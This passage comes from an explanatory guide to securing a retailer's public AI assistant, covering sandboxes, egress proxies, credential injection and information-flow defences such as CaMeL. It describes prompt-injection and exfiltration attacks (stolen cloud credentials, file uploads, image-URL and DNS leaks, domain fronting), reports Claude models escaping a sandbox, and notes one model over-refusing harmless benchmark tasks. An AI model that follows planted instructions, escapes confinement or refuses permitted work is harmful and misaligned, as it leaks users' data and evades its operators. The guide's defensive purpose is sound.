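Anthropic also describes a flaw in Claude Code, which used to read a project's settings file before asking whether the developer trusted the project. An attacker could put a command in that file, and it would run before any protection applied. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before processing such files. The retailer could make the same mistake if its orchestrator unpacked a customer's upload to inspect it before passing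 it to the sandbox, so the unpacking should happen inside the sandbox.

The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator that isolates its code tool should decide at the start which events to record outside the sandbox.

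The established isolation software held up across the three products, but Anthropic's custom filter for outgoing traffic failed. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but it has little reason to invent faults in them. The retailer is probably better off configuring gVisor or Firecracker carefully than building anything new.

A sandbox is meant to guard against the model's own actions as well as against attackers. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox to finish a task a user had given them.

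### Confining other people's tool servers

Installing someone else's MCP server means running that person's code. These servers often run as part of the agent's own system with all its permissions, so a malicious or compromised one can read any file the agent can. Anthropic moved the local MCP servers in Cowork out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. It treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A company with a public assistant should be stricter, since its customers have no say in which servers it installs.

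Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to confine such servers without changing their code. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. Whoever runs the server then narrows each ability to particular folders, addresses or settings. AgentBound starts the server in its own container with only those permissions. In the published design, the user approves the permissions, but on a public assistant the operator should set them before launch.

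The researchers first tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal a secret key. Without a container, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. They then tried malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on two of four servers in one collection and six of ten in the other, plus some of the attacks by a seventh.

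AgentBound stopped an attack from a fake Google Maps server that secretly switched to the attacker's address. The connection failed because the container could contact only the real Google Maps address. The attacks that got through stayed within the granted permissions. For example, the description of a server that provides the time included instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and the model followed them using a different tool that had permission to make payments. Fourteen servers are too few to estimate how often AgentBound would work, but the pattern is what one would expect from a sandbox, which limits the resources a server can access but not the text it sends to the model.

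Writing manifests by hand is slow, so the researchers had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They report that the servers' developers judged 80.9% of the drafts correct, but this figure rests on few answers. The researchers contacted the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters did not reply. The percentages in the paper work out to 17 developers who accepted the draft, four who rejected it and four who were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the share who accepted among the 21 who had decided.

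Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The models' drafts matched theirs for 28 of these and differed by one ability for another 14. Most of the errors left out an ability the server needed, which would make the server fail rather than give it too much access. The drafts are therefore a good start, but someone should still check them. Nearly 80% of the 296 servers read environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and keys, so the reviewer should check that each server receives only its own variables.

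The delay from the container is unlikely to bother anyone. The container added 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, depending on the server and computer, and then an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation.

A container around a server applies the same permissions to everyone who uses it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that a server may handle requests from several users at once, and each may need different limits. They propose much smaller sandboxes inside each tool, around every action that writes a file or uses the network. Each request comes with its own rules, such as the one folder where that user's files belong. Because a developer could forget to add a sandbox, separate software analyses the tool's code to find any of these actions without one.

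The researchers tried the idea on one real MCP server, where the analysis found unprotected actions. The approach depends on tool developers adding the sandboxes, and few have a reason to do so yet. In the meantime, the retailer can run a separate copy of a third-party server for each customer session, in its own container and with access only to that customer's files. This uses more memory but works with existing servers unchanged.

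## How are outbound connections and credentials controlled?

A program can steal data from its sandbox without breaking out. Suppose the business customer's list of 400 purchases contains a planted instruction, and the model writes a program that follows it. The program is allowed to read the list as part of its job, and with an open network connection it can also send the list to a stranger's server. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, adds in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that such a program could also scan the operator's internal network. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can contact.

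A model can't be trusted to refuse an instruction to leak credentials. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't estimate how often such attacks work. Anthropic's defences in the model had no sign of an attack to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Judges that compare a tool call with the user's request would have missed it for the same reason. Only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the theft.

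Limiting network access doesn't stop a malicious visitor from stealing a secret that is already inside the sandbox, such as a password. A program can print the secret in the chat window without opening any connection.

### A request through an egress proxy

The retailer's code tool needs no network access for most of its work. But suppose the retailer lets it contact one outside service, the payment provider, so that a program can check which of the 400 purchases the retailer has already refunded.

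An egress proxy is a server outside the sandbox that forwards only the requests its rules allow. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime includes one, and Claude Code uses the runtime to confine shell commands. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens to a request on Linux:

1. The program runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the outside, so a direct request to the payment provider fails.
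2. Settings inside the sandbox point web tools to the proxy. Programs that ignore these settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its network address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the machine itself or the address where cloud machines fetch their own credentials.
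5. The proxy passes the encrypted connection through. An experimental setting makes it decrypt the request first.

The operator should also log every request, including refused ones. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends logging all traffic at the proxy. If a code tool has no reason to make outbound connections, even one refused connection is worth investigating.

Claude Code's defaults suit a developer at a keyboard. It prompts the user to approve each new domain, and if the sandbox can't start, it runs commands without one. With a public assistant, nobody suitable is there to approve domains, so the retailer should use Claude Code's settings to block every unlisted domain and to prevent code from running without the sandbox.

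INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that versions of the runtime before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the operator had listed no allowed domains. The entry rates the flaw at only 1.8 out of 10, but a cautious operator who left the list empty to block all network access could have lost the whole protection.

Cloud services offer the same kind of control. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes three modes: allow all connections, deny all connections, or allow only listed destinations. The default is to allow all connections, so if an operator sets no policy, strangers' code can connect to anything on the internet. The operator can set the policy when it creates the sandbox, so that the policy applies before any code runs.

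Vercel's "deny everything" mode also blocks DNS lookups, which find the network address for a name and can carry data out of the sandbox. For example, a lookup for "7731.thief.example" normally reaches a name server controlled by the owner of thief.example, who can then read the customer number, 7731. Vercel warns that a policy listing only address ranges, with no domains, leaves lookups unrestricted. The hardened Kubernetes template blocks all outgoing traffic except lookups, so it has the same gap unless the operator restricts which names the sandbox can look up.

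### Encrypted requests

HTTPS encrypts almost everything in a web request, but programs usually send the hostname unencrypted at the start of the connection. By default, Anthropic's proxy and Vercel's firewall both use the hostname the program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection, without decrypting the rest. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it names an allowed site in the unencrypted part and a different site in the encrypted request. If the same provider hosts both sites and doesn't compare the names, the request reaches the second site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such mismatches, but its firewall doesn't prevent domain fronting by default.

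The proxy has to decrypt a request to check its contents, apply its rules, and then encrypt the request again. Programs in the sandbox will reject the connection unless the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, with a private key that never enters the sandbox. Someone who stole one sandbox's key could not use it to read another customer's traffic.

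A proxy that decrypts requests still needs a filter to control their content. Anthropic's experimental setting decrypts requests so that the proxy can insert credentials, but it doesn't add a content filter. Decryption also means the proxy handles customer data in readable form, so the retailer has to protect the proxy and be careful about what it logs.

### The payment key in two designs

The payment provider answers only requests that carry the retailer's secret key. In the simplest design, the retailer puts the key in an environment variable inside the sandbox, where every program can read it, and the program that calls the provider adds the key to its requests.

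With credential injection, the key stays outside the sandbox. The program sends its request without a key, or with a placeholder if a tool requires one. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that it is going to the payment provider, adds the real key and forwards it. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents and Anthropic's runtime both use placeholders.

| What a malicious program tries | Key inside the sandbox | Key added by the proxy |
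|---|---|---|
| Print the key in its output | Works, and the reply may show it to the visitor | Prints a placeholder or nothing |
| Send the key to another site | Works unless the network rules block that site | Has no key to send |
| Let a thief use the key next week | Works until the retailer cancels the key | Fails |
| Issue refunds during the session | Works if the key permits refunds | Works too, unless a rule blocks it |

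The last row is the confused deputy problem again. The program can't read the key, but it can still use the proxy's authority. The retailer should therefore ask the payment provider for a key that can only read, if it offers one, and limit which requests receive the key. In Vercel's rule format, the limit could look like this:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.payments.example": [
      {
        "match": {
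          "path": { "startsWith": "/v1/payments/" },
          "method": ["GET"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "x-api-key": "the real key" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

GET requests are for reading data, and POST requests usually create or change it. The first rule adds the key to requests that read payments. The second blocks all other requests, including a POST that would issue a refund.

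Even this rule lets the program read any customer's payments, because the key belongs to the shop. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows how a proxy can use a different secret for each sandbox. This would solve the problem if the payment provider issued a separate key for each shopper, but few shops can count on that.

Anthropic's deployment guide describes another approach, in which a tool outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. The retailer's orchestrator could fetch the payment records for this customer's 400 purchases and place them in the sandbox as a file. The program then needs neither a key nor a network connection. This is clearly the better design for the retailer. Credential injection is worth the added complexity when nobody can predict which requests a program will need to make, as with a coding agent.

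### When an allowed address is the way out

Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a way around the list that the security firm PromptArmor found in January 2026. Hidden instructions in a file could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on the list.

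Anthropic concluded that an allowed domain is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination. Allowing a domain also allows everything a program can do there, including uploading to other people's accounts. Docker similarly warns about broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can publish content.

After Anthropic's fix, a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check had to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by other customers' software.

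The retailer's payment provider poses the same problem if a thief can open an account there and store text in it. A proxy that replaces whatever key the program supplied with the retailer's key would help, since the data would then go to the retailer's account. This works only if the provider doesn't accept a key anywhere else in the request.

### Narrower rules and their upkeep

A proxy that decrypts requests can also check what they do. In the hosted version of Claude Code, Anthropic puts a proxy between the sandbox and GitHub. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is changing only the branch (line of work) the user chose, and only then attaches the real GitHub token.

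Rules about HTTP methods are easier to write, but people can easily overrate them. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* has an example that logs and blocks every request except GET, whatever the destination. This stops a program from changing records on sites where GET requests only read data. The program can still steal data, because the address in a GET request can contain a customer's name and postcode, so a method rule needs a domain list as well.

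Small differences in how products interpret rules can also undo them:

- In Vercel's firewall, a request that matches no rule still reaches the allowed domain, only without the key. Blocking it takes a final refusal like the one in the payment example.
- A Vercel rule that allows a range of network addresses bypasses the domain rules for those addresses.
- In Anthropic's runtime, the proxy replaces a placeholder with the real secret on requests to every allowed domain unless the operator names particular ones. A payment key could then go to a site that hosts software packages.
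- At E2B, a rule that adds a credential doesn't open access to the site, so the operator has to allow the site separately.

The lists also grow over time, as when a developer adds a domain to get one library working and nobody removes it. Some companies supply ready-made lists. The one from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, includes GitHub, two large package registries and the services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of these accept uploads from anyone with an account, so the list suits a coding agent better than a shop's code tool. LangChain also warns that a change to a company's policy doesn't automatically reach existing sandboxes, and that a sandbox resumed after a pause keeps its old network settings. The retailer can avoid this by destroying sandboxes after each session.

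Programs often need the network only at the start, to install software. Cloudflare and Vercel both let an operator open the connection for the installation and then close it without restarting the sandbox. The retailer should load the customer's file only after closing the connection. Better still, the retailer can build the software into the sandbox's template and never open the connection.

Credential injection makes keys easier to replace. The retailer changes its payment key at the proxy, and on Cloudflare, every sandbox's next request uses the new one.

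### Links and images in the reply

These controls don't apply to requests from the customer's own browser. Suppose a planted review tells the assistant to end its answer with an image from the attacker's server, and to add the customer's postcode to the image's address. When the chat window displays the answer, the browser automatically requests the image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of each request and commonly logs it. The attacker reads the postcode from the log, and the customer may notice only a broken image.

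A link does the same if the customer clicks it. PromptArmor notes that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of links in a message, so the data can leave without a click as soon as the assistant replies. Willison (2024) writes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that apps that post to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages. A retailer that also answers customers through a messaging app should switch off previews or send no links there.

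The first defence is to clean the output. Before the chat window displays a reply, ordinary code removes images, scripts and any link that doesn't lead to the retailer's own site. To show a picture of a lamp, the model can supply a product number, and the retailer's code can look up the picture's address. The same code should look up link addresses too, because an address on the retailer's site could still redirect visitors elsewhere. Cleaning also stops scripts like the one testers ran in Eurostar's chat window.

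A content security policy is a useful second layer of protection. The retailer's web server sends it with a page to tell the browser where the page may load content from. For example, `img-src 'self'` allows images only from the page's own site. If the cleaning code misses an image from another site, the browser still won't request it. The policy can also block scripts that an attacker inserts into the page.

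The policy restricts what a page loads, but it doesn't stop a customer from clicking an ordinary link to another site. A shop that loads images from advertisers and other outside hosts may also need a long list of allowed sites, and data could leak through any of them, as in Cowork. The retailer can put the chat window in a separate frame with its own short list. The website's policy doesn't cover messages opened in an email program, so the assistant's emails should use fixed templates and contain no addresses written by the model.

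This channel matters mostly for indirect prompt injection, since a visitor who attacks the assistant directly can simply read the reply.

A general assistant needs to open pages all over the web, so developers can't limit it to one shop's addresses. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built a check that looks for information from the conversation in an outgoing request. If it finds any, ChatGPT shows the user what it would transmit and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. An attacker might still assign a harmless-looking address to each letter, so that the order of visits spells out a word. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, suggests refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, which would reduce the leak but not end it. The post also expresses doubt that every developer at OpenAI will know about the check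 and use it in new features.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off features that could send data out, instead of judging each request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began to extend it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is optional, and OpenAI recommends it only for people who handle sensitive data.

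When Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies and can't download files for analysis. Its research and agent features are off, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. Users can still upload their own files.

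OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that no data will leak, and that a planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers found a flaw that let data out despite Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed it in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

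Lockdown Mode is a setting for ChatGPT users, so the retailer can't switch it on for its own assistant. The retailer can still copy the idea, for instance by having the assistant search a stored copy of a manufacturer's manuals instead of the live site.

OpenAI's advice on connected apps is also useful to the retailer. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable apps in company workspaces, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, and writing to one as a high risk if an attacker might be able to see the result. By that standard, a tool that posts the assistant's answers under product reviews would be an outbound connection. A thief could read a customer's details there, and an egress proxy would record only a request to the retailer's own website.

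## What if every single step is permitted but the sequence does harm?

Suppose the bulb holder on a customer's lamp has snapped, and she asks the retailer's assistant to email the lamp's maker for a spare. The assistant looks up her order, which she is allowed to see. It then emails the maker, which is on the retailer's list of approved recipients. Both calls pass their checks. But the assistant pastes the whole order into the email, so the maker learns her home address and that she also bought a book about divorce.

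No attacker caused this leak, though someone could cause the same one on purpose by planting an instruction. A rule that covers only a single call can't easily catch the leak, since the email is harmful only because of where its text came from. The retailer can write rules that take earlier calls into account, label data and check the labels before a tool runs, or have a person approve the email.

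### Rules about earlier calls

The retailer could forbid any email to an outside address once the assistant has read private data. The orchestrator then only has to record whether an order lookup has happened in this session. The rule would still allow an email followed by a lookup, since the email can't contain an order that the model has not yet read.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes research systems with more elaborate rules of this kind. For example, *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects banned combinations of actions. Operators can already buy something similar in Amazon's AgentCore, which lets them use the Dogwood language to write rules about earlier calls.

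History rules are easy to apply, but they also block harmless actions. The retailer's assistant looks up an order in a large share of its conversations, and after that it could not email the maker, even to ask whether the part exists. The rule must also last as long as the data does, so if the assistant's memory carries the order into next week's conversation, the ban must carry over too.

For a common task like this one, it is easier for the retailer to replace the free-text email with a form that holds only a product number and a fault chosen from a list.

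### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older idea from computer security that several groups have adapted to agents. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it:

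readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who may not know the sales figures yet. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the software could send it.

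Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two basic rules to check before a tool runs:

- A tool that does something consequential may run only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

Only the customer and the retailer may read the lamp order, so the second rule stops the email to the maker. If the order system labels each field separately, the product number can still be sent to the maker without the home address.

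Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. To be safe, the software assumes it used everything and gives each output the strictest label in the conversation. After the assistant has read one customer review, every later call counts as untrusted, and the labels work much like the blunt history rule. The better designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools.

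### CaMeL, step by step

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model chooses the tools but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this design. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it also fixes a flaw in his proposal. Under the original design, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an attacker's email address, which the agent would then use.

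In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted form of the Python language. For the lamp it might write:

```python
order = look_up_order("48213")
page = search_help("how to contact the lamp's maker")
address = quarantined_model("Find the maker's email address", page)
message = quarantined_model("Ask for a new bulb holder", order)
send_email(recipient=address, body=message)
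```

The system then works through the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes this program from the customer's request and the tool descriptions alone. It never receives the order or the help page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and stores each result in a variable.
3. When a line calls for reading comprehension, the quarantined model reads the stored text and returns an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
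4. The interpreter records which values each new value came from.
5. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks the origins of the recipient and the message against the operator's policies.

By the last line, the interpreter has these records:

| Value | Came from | Trusted | May be read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order` | Order system | Yes, if it holds no free text such as gift messages | Customer and retailer |
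| `page` | Help search, which may return reviews | No | Anyone |
| `address` | `page` | No | Anyone |
| `message` | `order` | Same as `order` | Customer and retailer |

The recipient check fails unless the address is on the retailer's approved list. Even if it is, the policy on who can read the order stops the email, because the maker isn't allowed to.

A planted review can't add a second email to this program, because the program was complete before any model read the review. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this protects only the order of the actions. Planted text can still change a value or steer the program into a harmful branch it already contains, such as "if the item is faulty, issue a refund". CaMeL therefore needs policies as well as a fixed program.

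Planning first makes open-ended requests harder to handle. If a customer writes "please sort out whatever is wrong with my order", the privileged model has to write a plan that covers every possible problem before the actual one has been identified. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) traced most of the failed tasks in their tests to this kind of early commitment. They also had to describe the exact output of every tool in advance, because the model writes the code that handles the results before the tools run.

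FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives up less flexibility. Its planning model chooses one tool at a time, and the software hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question and see the answer, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. But Zhou and Zhang warn that one word can be enough to do harm. If the planner asks whether a manager approved the release of a document, a false "yes" releases it.

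### What AgentDojo measures

Most researchers test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and, in the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, 35 attacker goals. In each attack run, the agent works on a task while its tools return data containing planted instructions for one of the goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attack runs. AgentDojo records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal.

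*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an independent rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks and results for a new agent called RANDORI. *SPA* (2026) tests another system that plans first and then checks labels.

| System | AgentDojo tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 |
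| FIDES with GPT-4o | All four settings, averaged | 60.6% | 50.0% | 0 |
| SPA | All four settings | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |
| RANDORI with GPT-5.2 | Banking | Checks are always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The checks stopped every attack on three of the four systems, but they also blocked many legitimate tasks. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent with no protection completed about 84% of tasks. With label checks but no data hidden from the model, it completed 42%, and FIDES recovered only part of that loss.

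*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for CaMeL across all four settings. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of one tool call at a time, finished 59 but did not stop every attack.

The banking figures are imprecise because there are only 16 banking tasks. The 95% interval around CaMeL's 37.5% extends about 27 percentage points in each direction. RANDORI's better score also depends on allowing its planning model to mark a source as trusted for the task before it reads any outside data. Both successful attacks exploited this permission. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

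The loss of usefulness seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, which isolates the effect of planning first. The task completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### How much does a zero prove?

A score of 0 out of 949 puts the true success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like the ones in the set, and many of those have become less effective. With no defence, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 8.3% against the newer Kimi-K2.5, according to *ATrust* (2026). Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5, which leaves no room for a defence to show any benefit. They caution against calling that model immune, since attackers who adapted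 their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

Results can also vary widely with the attacks used. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of another set of attacks got past CaMeL with its normal tracking, but none got past a stricter version.

The scoring also has problems. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues found that none was real. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, possibly because it recognised a benchmark about prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that for about two-thirds of the banking pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. Making the plan first is enough to stop those attacks, so they provide no evidence about the labels.

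*Bounded Agents* uses a tougher method, which assumes the attacker already controls the model. The test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The result then depends on the security control being tested and hardly at all on how easily the model can be manipulated, so it won't go out of date when better models are released.

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on which attacks are chosen for testing. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes a computer-checked proof that programs in its small programming language can't break the rules on where data may flow. The proof assumes that developers have labelled every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. It also doesn't cover data that the planning model has declared trustworthy.

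Like Progent, which generates rules for each task, these systems and tests trust the user's request, which is a problem for a public assistant. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust among CaMeL's gaps. The labels on who may read which data still protect other customers, since they don't depend on the visitor's honesty.

### Is the guarantee worth the lost tasks?

In the SPA tests, planning first had already cut the successful attacks to four. The label checks stopped those four but also lowered task completion from 53% to 29%. A bank might accept that trade-off for payments, but a shop would probably switch the checks off if its assistant failed at most ordinary tasks.

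The retailer can get much of the benefit with less work because its customers mostly want the same few things. A developer can write and test the program for a return or a spare-part request by hand, and let the model fill in the details. Full information-flow control makes more sense when an assistant has to use private records to write free text to outsiders, and nobody can list its tasks in advance.

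In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its free toolkit for building agents, so operators can already try it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how a developer labels each data source and states what each tool accepts. The software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If the retailer forgot to label its review search, the software would treat a planted review as trusted text and warn nobody.

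GitHub's MCP server can also attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental setting that checks those labels for some tools. For other servers, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds labels, though someone has to describe each tool's output and write its rules. The labels are not part of the MCP standard, and Microsoft is still seeking agreement on a proposal. CaMeL remains a research prototype.

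### Who should approve a blocked call?

When a check stops a call, the system can refuse the call or ask a person to approve it. That person must have authority over whatever is at stake. The customer can approve sending her own address to the lamp's maker, but she can't approve a refund, because the money belongs to the retailer.

Even the right person stops reading approval requests after seeing enough of them. Willison writes that people who face constant prompts end up saying yes to everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this fatigue. Few measurements support these warnings, and even the 93% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes.

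The obvious fix is to ask for approval less often, as Claude Code does with its sandbox. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that considers the rules while planning, so it can choose a route that needs fewer approvals. In the lamp example, such an agent could send only the product number. When approval is unavoidable, Microsoft recommends showing where untrusted data came from, or what data would go to whom.

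Staff review is worth its delay when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a request is improper, *c* the share of improper requests that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss if one goes through, and *k* the cost of a review, including the customer's annoyance at waiting. Suppose 2% of refund requests are improper, reviewers catch half of them, and each review costs $4. Review is then worth its cost when the potential loss is more than $400, so the $90 refund for the lamp should go through automatically and a $900 refund should wait for a person.

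If the retailer sends so many requests for review that tired staff catch only a quarter of the improper ones, the threshold rises to $800. Reviewing 1% of a million monthly conversations for two minutes each would also take about 333 hours of staff time a month, or roughly two full-time employees.

The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken refund by charging the customer again, but it can't take back an address it has emailed to the lamp's maker. An email containing private data therefore warrants review at a much lower value than a refund does.

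### Changed plans and stale approvals

An approval covers a particular action under particular conditions, and both can change while an agent works. Suppose the retailer's staff approve a replacement lamp, and the assistant then finds it is out of stock. A refund would also satisfy the customer, but nobody approved one. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent first gets enough access to investigate the task, and must ask separately for any wider access once it knows what the task requires.

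*DRIFT* (2025) instead lets the agent revise its plan and its rules during the task, which preserves more of its usefulness. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 71.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it completed 73.4%, compared with 78.3% without protection. As with Progent, untrusted text the agent has just read may influence the revisions.

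An approval can also remain valid after it has served its purpose. Suppose staff approve a $300 refund and the payment provider doesn't respond, so it's unclear whether the refund went through. Ordinary payment software would resend the request with the same identifier so that the provider could recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its approach instead. It could try two refunds of $150 or offer store credit, and the identifiers would no longer match. Withdrawing the approval would prevent another attempt but would not cancel a request that the provider had already received.

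The refund server can prevent most of this if it ties each approval to one order and one total. It should count a refund with an unknown outcome as paid until the provider confirms otherwise.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Several agents that share a limit also need the same record of totals. If a chat agent and an email agent may each refund up to $200 on an order, a customer who contacts both could get $400. The server has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the same $200 at the same moment.

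Some combinations are harder to spot in a list of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes mapping which agents write to places that others read, and which can message each other. The map treats every messaging link as two-way, because a reply can carry a planted instruction back to the sender. The paper presents a theory and a worked example but doesn't test the approach on a real company. Its concern is similar to the one behind an older rule called separation of duty, under which whoever requests a payment may not also approve it.

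Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and protected each with CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrating agent both handled this text as data, as they should under CaMeL. But the orchestrating agent put the summary into its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated everything in the request as trusted, so its planning model followed the planted instruction and emailed the details out. The researchers fixed the flaw by giving agents a separate channel for data and having the interpreter keep tool results out of the written instructions.

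They then tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the separate channel. The 0.2% comes from the benchmark's fixed attacks, so an attacker who targeted the flaw could succeed more often.

The retailer avoids this problem as long as it has a single assistant. If it later adds an email agent, the chat agent should send that agent a template name and a set of labelled values, never a paragraph that mixes the retailer's instructions with a customer's words.

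## How do companies combine these controls in practice?

The retailer doesn't have to create all of these controls itself. It can rent an assistant from a customer-service platform, assemble one from a cloud provider's services, or build one from open-source parts. Most of the controls are available in all three arrangements, but the retailer has to find out which ones are already on.

### Renting from a customer-service platform

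Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, supplies many controls, but the operator's code behind each custom tool has to keep one customer from reaching another's data. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an agent that serves employees runs its custom tools with the permissions of the employee who asked, while an agent that serves customers runs them under its own identity. A public assistant on Agentforce therefore acts through a kind of service account, whose permissions don't depend on which customer is asking.

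Salesforce provides ready-made steps for this. Suppose a visitor who isn't logged in asks about order 48213:

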